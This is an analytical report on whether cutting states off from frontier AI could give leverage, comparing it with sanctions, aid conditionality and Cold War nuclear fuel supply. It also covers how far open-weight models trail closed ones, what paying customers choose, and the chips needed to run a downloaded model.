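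Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied the terms that recipients could negotiate. The World Bank attaches conditions to its loans, such as privatising state companies or publishing budgets, while China usually asks for few policy changes. Hernandez compared the average number of conditions per World Bank project in 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013 with the Chinese aid each country had received the year before. The comparison controlled for permanent differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them.

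When Chinese aid multiplied by about 2.7 (one log point), the World Bank imposed 16 per cent fewer conditions, so a loan that would have carried 20 conditions would carry about 17. The abstract of the 2017 journal version gives a 15 per cent reduction for every "percentage-point" increase in Chinese aid. That would be a much larger effect, and it is unlikely to be the intended meaning because the working paper uses logarithms.

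Even the smaller estimate is uncertain, because it loses statistical significance in one version of the model with fewer control variables, and the data on Chinese aid start only in 2000 and come from media reports. According to McLean, Clark and Dolan found that Chinese aid had no effect on how strict the World Bank's conditions were. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (2020) found that the topics of the conditions depended much more on the year of a loan than on the borrower. That study covers the content of conditions, not their number, but it gives reason to doubt that individual borrowers could bargain for very different treatment.

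The average may also leave out the borrowers with the best alternatives. In the early 2000s, Angola turned down a World Bank and International Monetary Fund programme that would have required it to be more transparent about its finances. It took a $2 billion loan from China instead, with oil as collateral. Hernandez uses Angola as an example of a borrower that could turn to another lender, but the statistical analysis excludes it because the World Bank's database contains no conditions for Angola.

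McLean finds stronger effects for the conditions that governments have most reason to resist. Among 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017, borrowers that voted more like China at the United Nations accepted fewer conditions on matters such as government accountability. A borrower whose voting was one standard deviation further from China's than the average accepted about 1.1 more conditions on public administration. Projects with any such conditions had 2.1 on average. Each additional Chinese aid project was associated with only about 1 per cent fewer conditions overall. McLean interprets closeness to China as a sign that a borrower really could switch to China for support. It may also reflect the borrower's type of government, although the analysis controls for its level of democracy.

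Closeness to the United States, the World Bank's most influential shareholder, also reduced the number of conditions a borrower faced. A powerful ally can evidently help a borrower without offering it replacement money. Hernandez also cites Kilby's finding that borrowers that broke World Bank conditions received less money only if they weren't political allies of the United States.

These World Bank studies mostly concern the terms a borrower agrees to rather than whether it keeps them. McLean counts "prior actions", which a government must complete before the Bank approves the loan. A borrower that negotiates easier terms may comply with all of them. Early's sanctions cases and Dunning's aid data are more relevant to whether a state will keep a promise not to build frontier AI.

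### How far the record applies to AI

Early's results suggest that a state that loses access to American AI might offset much of the loss through one commercial supplier, which could be based in a country friendly to the United States. The state would not need a government willing to rescue it for political reasons. But the supplier would need an adequate model to sell, and very few countries can supply a frontier model, whereas many can sell food or machine parts. A reseller of American models can itself lose access.

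An open-weight model differs from both kinds of black knight because no government can take back a copy the state has already downloaded. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could stop sending aid to North Korea, and Washington could press Turkey to stop its gold trade.

Aid donors usually have less leverage than the supplier of a frontier model might, because a Chinese loan can replace a Western one almost exactly. The Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how much a benefit without a substitute can matter. In 2008 it was negotiating a $9.2 billion deal with Chinese companies, but signing would have disqualified it from large-scale debt relief by the World Bank and Western donors. China was not offering to replace that relief, and the Congolese government cut the deal to $3 billion. The supplier of a frontier model could have similar leverage if its model did something valuable that no other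 model could do.

Time may be the most important difference between sanctions and the withdrawal of AI benefits. In Early's analysis, sanctions against a state without outside help were most likely to succeed between four and ten years after they began. A state that has started to build frontier AI could finish long before then, so revocation would have to work mainly by deterring the attempt. The sanctions record is least informative about deterrence because it omits the threats that succeeded. It also offers little evidence about goods that only a handful of states can supply, for which nuclear fuel is a closer comparison.

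## What happened when the United States stopped being the only seller of reactor fuel?

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, and an enrichment plant raises that share to a few per cent. Enrichment plants cost billions of dollars, and until the early 1970s the United States supplied almost all the enriched fuel outside the communist countries. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a country that bought one could expect to depend on the American government for decades.

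Washington used this dependence to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Customers that bought American fuel had to accept safeguards, even on reactors from another country. Safeguards are the inspections and accounts that check whether nuclear material has gone into a weapons programme. The U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, which reviewed enrichment policy for President Ford in late 1974, explained that being an attractive supplier helped the United States obtain promises from customers, and that their need to refuel then helped to enforce those promises.

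The US government worried most about the plants that make nuclear fuel. An enrichment plant can also produce uranium pure enough for a bomb. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium, the other bomb material, from used reactor fuel. A country that owned such plants would be much closer to a weapon and would need less American fuel.

### Full order books and new sellers

In 1971 President Nixon decided that private companies should build America's next enrichment plants. To prepare the market for them, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's three plants, raised its prices and demanded stricter contracts. By 1974 customers had booked the entire capacity of the existing plants, and no company had committed to building a new one. The Commission stopped signing long-term contracts and classified almost half of the requests it had already received as conditional. The White House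 assured foreign customers that they would get their fuel, but the study group acknowledged that they would have preferred contracts.

Other sellers were preparing to enter the market. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands expanded their plans for Urenco, their joint enrichment company. France decided to build a large plant for Eurodif, a consortium with several other countries, and the Soviet Union had begun selling enrichment to Western Europe. According to State Department papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *NSSM 209* (1974), a file on enrichment policy, the European companies offered customers better terms on how early they had to commit and how they could withdraw.

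Eurodif's plant did not open until 1979, but American leverage over new customers began to fall well before then. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1974 would not need fuel for several years, so it could choose a supplier whose plant did not yet exist. American officials expected to win only about half of the future foreign market.

In the same file, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that European enrichment technology might spread to countries likely to want a bomb, probably with weaker safeguards than the United States would have required. It also worried that some customers would stop needing enriched fuel. Canada sold the CANDU reactor, which runs on natural uranium. The CANDU is well suited to making plutonium for weapons and is hard to safeguard.

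These officials wanted a new American plant, so they had a reason to emphasise the damage. The State Department also accepted that foreign governments had begun enrichment programmes before the shortage because they wanted more energy independence. American policy probably sped up the rivals' arrival but did not cause it. The department thought customers cared more about reliability than price.

### Why pressure worked on South Korea but not on Brazil

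In December 1974 South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, secretly decided to develop nuclear weapons. The United States had chosen a few years earlier to withdraw about a third of its troops from the country, and Park doubted that the rest would stay. His government began negotiating with France for a small reprocessing plant. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) describes how American officials threatened to stop helping South Korea's civilian nuclear programme and to bring the remaining troops home. South Korea cancelled the purchase within about a year.

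South Korea could buy nuclear technology from France instead of the United States, but no other country could replace the American soldiers. The United States was also South Korea's largest trading partner and held much of its debt. Cleary attributes the result more to this relationship than to skilful diplomacy, and nuclear fuel played at most a minor part. Washington also needed help from other suppliers. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* describes documents showing that both Canada and France worked with the Americans.

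Brazil's military government had asked the United States for enrichment technology and did not get it. In 1974, the United States stopped signing new fuel contracts. The next year, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil between two and eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to a CIA report that Cleary quotes, Brazil chose West Germany mainly because it would provide an enrichment plant. In theory, that plant would have been ready in time to fuel Brazil's reactors, so a threat to withhold American fuel would have had little force.

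That left Washington to persuade the seller, West Germany. The country was central to the defence of Europe, and its nuclear industry badly wanted the order, worth $2 billion to $8 billion. Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, met Chancellor Helmut Schmidt three times in 1975 without raising the deal. The Carter administration tried harder in early 1977, but West Germany went ahead. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) describes similar resistance from France, which also put its own commercial and strategic interests first.

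The Americans did persuade West Germany and Brazil to accept safeguards on the German equipment and on any Brazilian plant that used the same process within the next twenty years. The German enrichment process performed poorly, and Brazil postponed the reprocessing plant indefinitely. Brazil eventually learned to enrich uranium in its own secret programme. West Germany's offer had weakened American leverage even though the technology disappointed. A customer may discover how good an alternative is only after giving up its original supplier.

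A rival seller was available in both cases, so competition alone can't explain the different outcomes. Washington was willing to threaten South Korea with the loss of American protection. Brazil had less to lose, and stopping the sale would have meant a quarrel with West Germany. The two cases can't show which of these differences mattered more.

The United States had little to take away from Pakistan. In 1976 the Ford administration offered 100 fighter aircraft if Pakistan gave up plans to buy a French reprocessing plant. American arms sales had barely resumed after a ten-year embargo, so refusing to sell more would leave Pakistan roughly where it already was, as Kissinger observed. France eventually cancelled the plant, but Pakistan turned to enrichment and used it to build a bomb.

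### Who fuelled Tarapur?

The Tarapur power station near Bombay had four successive foreign fuel suppliers. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel its two American-built reactors until 1993, and India accepted safeguards on the station. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a different reactor, supplied by Canada. American deliveries to Tarapur became slow and irregular from 1975. In 1978 Congress barred fuel exports to countries without safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and India refused to accept such safeguards.

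In 1980 a U.S. Senate hearing considered two more fuel shipments to Tarapur, totalling about 38 tons. Washington released both, but India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, later said only one had arrived. The United States sent no more fuel after that.

The loss affected only one power station, Tarapur. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of India's parliament, that every other nuclear station in the country used natural uranium, for which India had enough capacity of its own. Tarapur could generate at most 320 megawatts, and India was unlikely to give up its option to build nuclear weapons for that. Fuel would have given Washington little leverage over the weapons programme even if no other country had been selling it.

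The cut-off also put the existing safeguards at risk. If the United States broke the 1963 agreement, India could argue that it was no longer bound by it either. According to Business India (1993), India could then have claimed the right to remove safeguards from Tarapur's used fuel and use the plutonium as it liked. Withdrawing a benefit can therefore free the recipient from promises it is still keeping.

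In July 1982 the United States itself proposed that France supply the fuel, in effect helping another supplier undercut its own embargo. The Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) records Rao's explanation of the plan. The 1963 agreement and the 1971 safeguards agreement that went with it would stay in force. The French did not object to India reprocessing the fuel, but they wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993, and India refused. One member of parliament doubted that anyone, even the Soviet Union, would supply fuel on the 1963 terms. Rao confirmed that no Soviet supply was planned.

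France took over as supplier, and the arrangement lasted until October 1993. France had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before and now wanted safeguards on all of India's nuclear facilities. The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones* dates the end of French supply to 1994, but Business India and Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) both gave October 1993 at the time. By then India had become more self-sufficient. The Americans had sent finished fuel rods, whereas France sent uranium gas that Indian engineers had to turn into fuel.

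China supplied India next, and its first consignment arrived in January 1995. In August 2000 Russia agreed to provide 58 tonnes, and it began deliveries early the next year. India had run out of fuel by then, according to the head of Russia's atomic energy agency. Each supplier that stopped caused India some trouble, but another always eventually replaced it.

Safeguards on India's Tarapur nuclear power station outlasted the original agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* dates them from 1994, which suggests that a new arrangement replaced the 1971 one. The United States had preserved inspections at Tarapur by finding India another fuel supplier, but it never got them extended to the rest of India's nuclear programme.

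### A cartel with exceptions

India's 1974 nuclear test convinced the United States and the Soviet Union that competition between sellers was dangerous. In 1975 they began working together to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. If every seller demands the same safeguards, a buyer can't get easier terms by switching.

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, calls the group a cartel and uses India to show what buyers could do without one. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's atomic programme accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then kept the Americans unsure whether they had reached a deal in Moscow. India also played Britain, Canada and France against one another, although all three were military allies. Gheorghe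 concludes that India got better technology at a better price and with fewer restrictions.

Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, but only two did between 1975 and 1990. North Korea acquired them later, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology also fell sharply after 1975. The timing fits Gheorghe's argument, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in the same decade, and ten countries are too few to separate the treaty's effect from the cartel's. Gheorghe expects supplier cartels to work best when one great power dominates and worst when several compete intensely. That is discouraging for any cartel of American and Chinese AI suppliers.

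In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members would no longer sell nuclear material to countries like India unless safeguards covered all their nuclear facilities. China could still supply Tarapur in 1995 because it had not yet joined the group. Russia was a member, but it delivered fuel in 2001, relying on an exception for shipments that a reactor needs to operate safely. The United States called the delivery a violation and said that an overwhelming majority of members had voiced strong concerns beforehand.

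In December 2004 Russia said that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules prevented it from sending India more fuel, but in 2006 it used the safety exception again to supply another 60 tonnes. Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006) reports that Indian officials defended the shipment as urgent and said they had asked the United States first. Withholding fuel is meant to force a reactor to shut down, so a safety exception can undo much of the threat if the supplier decides when it applies.

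In September 2008, the group made its largest exception, allowing its members to trade with India's safeguarded civilian facilities while the weapons programme continued. The United States had protested against Russia's shipment in 2001, but it now wanted a partnership with India and pressed for the exception. French, Russian and Kazakh companies signed supply contracts within about a year (IndiaSpend, *Can Modi’s Nuclear Deal Clean Up India’s Air?*), and one of the Russian contracts covered Tarapur.

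The restrictions did hurt India before then. World Nuclear News' *Russian industry celebrates at home and away* notes that India spent more than thirty years outside the international nuclear trade and had long been short of fuel. But India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and never accepted the cartel's condition.

In the 1970s, American officials relied on nuclear technology, finance and fuel to pressure other countries. By the 2010s the United States had lost much of its leverage in all three. That loss would matter most in a dispute like the one with Brazil, where Washington had few other threats it was willing to make. It would have mattered much less in South Korea, where the United States could threaten to withdraw its troops.

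### Fuel runs out, but a downloaded model does not

A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier can refuse each time the customer needs more. In early 2006 one of Tarapur's reactors had enough fuel for eight months and the other for eighteen, according to Rediff's *India receives Russian enriched uranium* (2006). Russia shipped enough for about five years. A closed AI model gives the supplier even more control, because the customer has no stock to draw on.

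A downloaded model needs no resupply, so a cartel of AI suppliers would have to act before anyone published the weights. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, could tighten their terms years after selling a reactor. The nearest nuclear equivalent to an open-weight model is a reactor that runs on natural uranium from the owner's own mines. Its owner doesn't have to buy enriched uranium, but India's reactors of this type also needed heavy water, a rare form of water that helps sustain the nuclear reaction. The Wisconsin Project reports that India smuggled heavy water from the Soviet Union, China and Norway in the 1980s. Similarly, a state with a downloaded model needs chips to run it.

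AI alternatives can also appear much faster than new fuel suppliers did. Urenco and Eurodif took years to build their plants, so American officials could see their leverage declining in time to respond. A developer can publish a model in a day, and customers everywhere can start using it immediately.

An AI supplier is better placed than a fuel supplier in one respect. Enriched uranium of the right grade works equally well whoever made it, so each new seller could replace American fuel almost completely, but a free model may replace only some of what a frontier model offers.

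## How much of what a frontier model offers can an open-weight model replace?

On 3 December 2026 the strongest closed model on sale was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the strongest downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. By one broad measure, Kimi was as good as the best closed model of three months earlier. It is a less complete replacement than this suggests, because open models trail by much longer in some skills than in others, and even a model that is only slightly behind can lack an ability that a state badly wants.

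### How to measure a lag

For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the capability lag was 64 days at release. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

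The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the recent trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on a day when, by Raschka's later measurement, it was 93 days. Dborin did not trust the extrapolation. The average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

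An open model's lag in days doesn't show how much ability a state would lose in a cut-off. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 93 days behind whether the leading closed model scored 340 or 400, because the lag depends only on when closed models passed 337. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) draws the same distinction between time and ability for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

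When closed models improve faster, open models can trail them by fewer months but fall further behind in ability. Suppose the best closed model gains 2 points a month and open models trail by six months, or 12 points. If the pace rises to 5 points a month and the lag falls to four months, they trail by 20 points. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought something like this had happened by July 2026, because Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors but "the months are denser now", meaning that closed models improved more in each month.

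A lag also measures only how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones, so it isn't a prediction of how long open models will need to match today's closed ones.

### Why the estimates run from two months to ten

Most other estimates of the lag are longer than Raschka's. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had found a gap of three months and 7 points. The scores are rough, and Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6, the top open model in its table that spring, runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's estimated score of 158.

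The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models with its own set of tests. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models' cyber skills in two ways. The first test was 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five tries at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost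 seven months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models had caught up somewhat. But two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results could not show whether open models would match those jumps.

By October the answer looked mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, as six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

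The longest estimates of how far open models trail the frontier come from tests with private questions. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the gap was roughly eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six months on the public ones. Public test scores can overstate a model's general ability because the questions and answers often appear in the web text that developers use for training, and because developers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on a particular test.

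Closed developers can do this too, but open developers probably have a stronger motive. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese open developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. He adds that it would be naive to attribute their success to this focus, since the models are strong in use. He says American companies pay very high prices for new training exercises, and the companies following them buy similar material later at a steep discount. This helps open models keep up in coding, where good exercises are plentiful, but leaves them weaker in newer areas such as accounting, law and health care.

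In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that 60 per cent of it relied on private questions or withheld answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12. Leaked questions may not explain all of that increase, because the company also replaced some tests with harder ones, which can separate models that had both done well on easy ones. Private tests may also favour closed models slightly, because a tester has to send the questions to a closed model's owner to run the model.

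All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model became publicly available. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the true frontier may be longer than the published figures. This matters for leverage when the offer includes early use of unreleased models, because a state that lost such access would fall back further than one that lost ordinary commercial access.

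### An average hides what is missing

Assessments of Kimi K3 differ. When Moonshot launched it in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* placed it just behind those two models on many benchmarks. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found it brittle in ways that suggested it had been tuned to the tests. Clark works for Anthropic, a competitor, but Mowshowitz also thought Kimi K3 was weaker than its benchmark scores suggested, and guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

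*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models finished it six and seven times. The government testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models used about 20 of these flaws to gain the power to run any program on the victim's machine, which is the most serious result an attacker can get from such a flaw. Kimi K3 did not achieve this with any of them.

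A government that wanted this one ability would have found Kimi K3 no replacement at all, whatever its average lag. For other work an open model may replace a closed one completely. The new tests by Artificial Analysis show the same unevenness in October 2026:

| Test | Best closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks done by typing commands into a computer) | below 67% | 67% |
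| CritPt v2, hard questions (research-level physics) | 72% | 45% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes good enough for a project to accept) | 46% | 28% |
| HLE-Diamond (very difficult exam questions) | 68% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 63% | 34% |

The open model is Kimi K3.1 Pro in every row except FrontierCode, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 did best. Two models at the same overall level can have very different strengths. Kimi K3.1 Pro is on a par with Claude Fable 5.1 in Raschka's index, but it scored 37 per cent on HLE-Diamond, while Fable 5.1 scored 60.

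When Artificial Analysis ran these tests, the best models with published weights scored 32 on the overall index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model. A state that lost access to Anthropic's models that week could not have downloaded a model that matched even Haiku. It could have paid Moonshot for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 but was not yet available to download. Moonshot published the weights eight days later, which gave a better fallback to every government with the chips to run so large a model.

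These scores do not directly measure the share of benefits a user would lose, because that often depends on whether the open model is good enough for the job. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind in cyber skills, but it was good enough for this job.

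Demanding users have also found open models good enough for their work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert describes AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple, some of them on their own organisations' machines. These are anecdotes, but the researchers could have used almost any model, and their work is close to what a state attempting breakout would need to do.

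### What paying customers choose

Most customers did not switch from closed models to open ones in 2025, although one would expect them to if open models were close replacements and much cheaper. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through a single connection. It records use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

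In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter's data with records from Microsoft's cloud service. They found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with the same score on an index of benchmarks. Yet open models consistently handled less than 30 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, and their share had been falling since August 2025.

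Nagle and Yue (2025) found much the same in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Closed models processed about 80 per cent of tokens at roughly six times the price of open ones, and so accounted for more than 95 per cent of revenue. Open models usually caught up with the leading closed ones within three to six months, but many customers still paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue calculate that moving all these customers to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent. Extrapolating to the whole market, they put the saving for 2025 at about $24.8 billion.

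Open models' low share of use looked settled at the end of 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the share at about a third and described roughly 30 per cent as the equilibrium.

Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in July 2026 that Chinese models handled about 58 per cent of the tokens that American companies used on the marketplace OpenRouter, three times their share in mid-January. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, and that six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of them.

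These figures do not give the open share directly, because some Chinese models are not open-weight. But the most popular model that week, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, has published weights. It handled 65 trillion tokens, or 31 per cent of the total, about as much as all open models together had a year earlier.

Open models can gain share without customers giving up closed ones, because total use can grow too. Use of OpenRouter grew about 29-fold in that year, from 7.2 trillion tokens a week. In November 2026, the three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion tokens a week, more than the whole marketplace a year before. So American models were used more even as they lost share, and much of the Chinese growth probably came from work that nobody would have done at higher prices.

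Price seems to have driven the rise more than closeness to the frontier. The four most-used models were all "Flash" versions, which developers design to be fast and cheap, and the most used of them had scored 26 points below Claude Opus 5.5 a month earlier. The strongest open models now offer smaller savings. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median open model near the frontier cost only about 15 per cent less than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest still cost about 90 per cent less. Yicai Global reports that foreign competitors remain strong in the tasks that customers pay most for.

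OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handled just under 1 per cent of all paid requests to language models in 2025. Its customers are mostly young companies that build apps. Programming made up nearly half of its use in the data that Demirer and colleagues studied, and role-play about 15 per cent. OpenRouter's data leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes closed models look less popular than they are. They also leave out everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines, which has the opposite effect. Customers who choose a marketplace built for switching between models are probably readier to switch than a ministry with a five-year contract.

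### Do customers need closed models, or had they just not switched?

One explanation for the low share in 2025 is that customers valued something benchmarks don't measure. The private tests support this, as does Lambert's experience that open models handle long texts less reliably and more often have to be restarted in the middle of a job. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones, so customers apparently paid for ability where they needed it. If this is right, benchmark scores overstate how good an open model would be as an outside option.

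The other explanation is inertia. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may have found switching difficult or expensive, trusted familiar brands, distrusted foreign models or simply not known about the alternatives, but they can't tell from their data which of these mattered. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others used one model over 90 per cent of the time. They also found that when one of several companies renting out the same model cut its price by 1 per cent, use of its service rose in the short run by only slightly more than 1 per cent. The companies differ in speed and reliability, but if customers respond so weakly to a lower price for the same model, it isn't surprising that they were slow to move to a different one.

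If inertia is the main reason customers have not switched to open models, a cut-off would force a change that many could have made already, and they would lose little after the disruption. The rise of Chinese models in 2026 fits this explanation and suggests that distrust of foreign models was not a lasting obstacle for American companies. But open models also improved greatly that year, so customers who had been waiting for better ones would have switched too.

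Even if every customer in 2025 had chosen with perfect information, the low share of open models would be weak evidence about leverage. Leverage depends on how much worse the remaining model is for a state that has been cut off, but customers choose whichever model is better after paying for it, even by a small margin. Suppose a closed model costs $6 and does a job worth $100 to a customer, while an open model costs $1. The customer will prefer the closed model as long as the open model's work is worth less than $95. Customers could therefore prefer closed models at six times the price even if an open model could replace 94 per cent of their value.

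How much an open-weight model can replace depends partly on whether the state is competing with anyone. An open model that translates tax forms well remains just as useful when a better closed model appears, but one that defends a network may not, because the attackers may be using the better model. A state that wants AI mainly for office work and public services could probably replace most of what it lost with the open models of late 2026. The loss would be much greater for a state that wants AI for cyber defence or advanced research, and being six months behind the frontier could be the most important part of it.

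## Can a cut-off state get the chips to run a free model?

An open-weight model costs nothing to download, but running one takes chips, electricity and engineers. A state that loses its American supplier could therefore have an excellent model but be able to offer it to only a few offices. This depends on how many people want to use the model, and for what.

### Fitting the model into memory

Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten can barely hold the model. At 8 bits per parameter, the state would need twenty H200s.

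According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. It has 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and uses 16 of them per token. The model is therefore much cheaper to run than its size suggests, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

Ten chips would not be enough in practice, because they would leave only about 10 gigabytes free. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* notes that Moonshot left some parts of the model out of the 4-bit format, which makes the file larger. The chips also need memory for each conversation to store the model's intermediate results for the text it has read. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's newer B300 at roughly $40,000, so 64 of those would cost less than $3 million before the rest of the equipment. Almost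 any government could pay that. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the government to declare a cluster of that size, since the limit is the computing power of sixteen H100s.

### Serving a million people

Suppose a million people use Kimi K3 every day as a chat assistant. Each sends ten requests, and for each one the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000, including reasoning that the user may never see. Use in the busiest hour is three times the hourly average. Suppose also that an H200 shared by many users can read 3,000 tokens a second or write 500. Reading is faster because the chip can process a whole passage at once but must write each reply one token at a time. Both speeds are rough assumptions, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

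The model then writes 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second, which takes an average of 231 chips. Reading 20 billion tokens a day takes another 77. In the busiest hour the total rises to about 930 chips, so a state with 1,000 could meet this demand with a small reserve.

A data centre with 1,000 H200s would cost a modest sum, about $80 million, and draw about 2 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. The estimate for the smaller data centre assumes the same cost and power per unit of computing power, since an H200 computes about as fast as an H100.

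AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, need far more computing power because they typically send the model their whole history again at every step. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) reports that the 1.54 million daily users of DeepSeek's agent software consumed around 92 trillion tokens a day in early November, or about 60 million per user.

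Most of those tokens are repeats, and DeepSeek caches its earlier results so that its chips don't have to process the same text twice. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that 97.2 per cent of input came from the cache on a service that DeepSeek runs on Huawei chips. Suppose that a million people used Kimi K3 as heavily as people use DeepSeek, that the model wrote 1 per cent of the tokens, and that the state's cache worked as well as DeepSeek's.

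| | Chat | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per user per day | 20,000 | 59.4 million |
| Share of those that the chips process afresh | 100% | 2.8% |
| Tokens written per user per day | 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Chips in use on average | about 310 | about 20,300 |
| Chips in use in the busiest hour | about 930 | about 61,000 |

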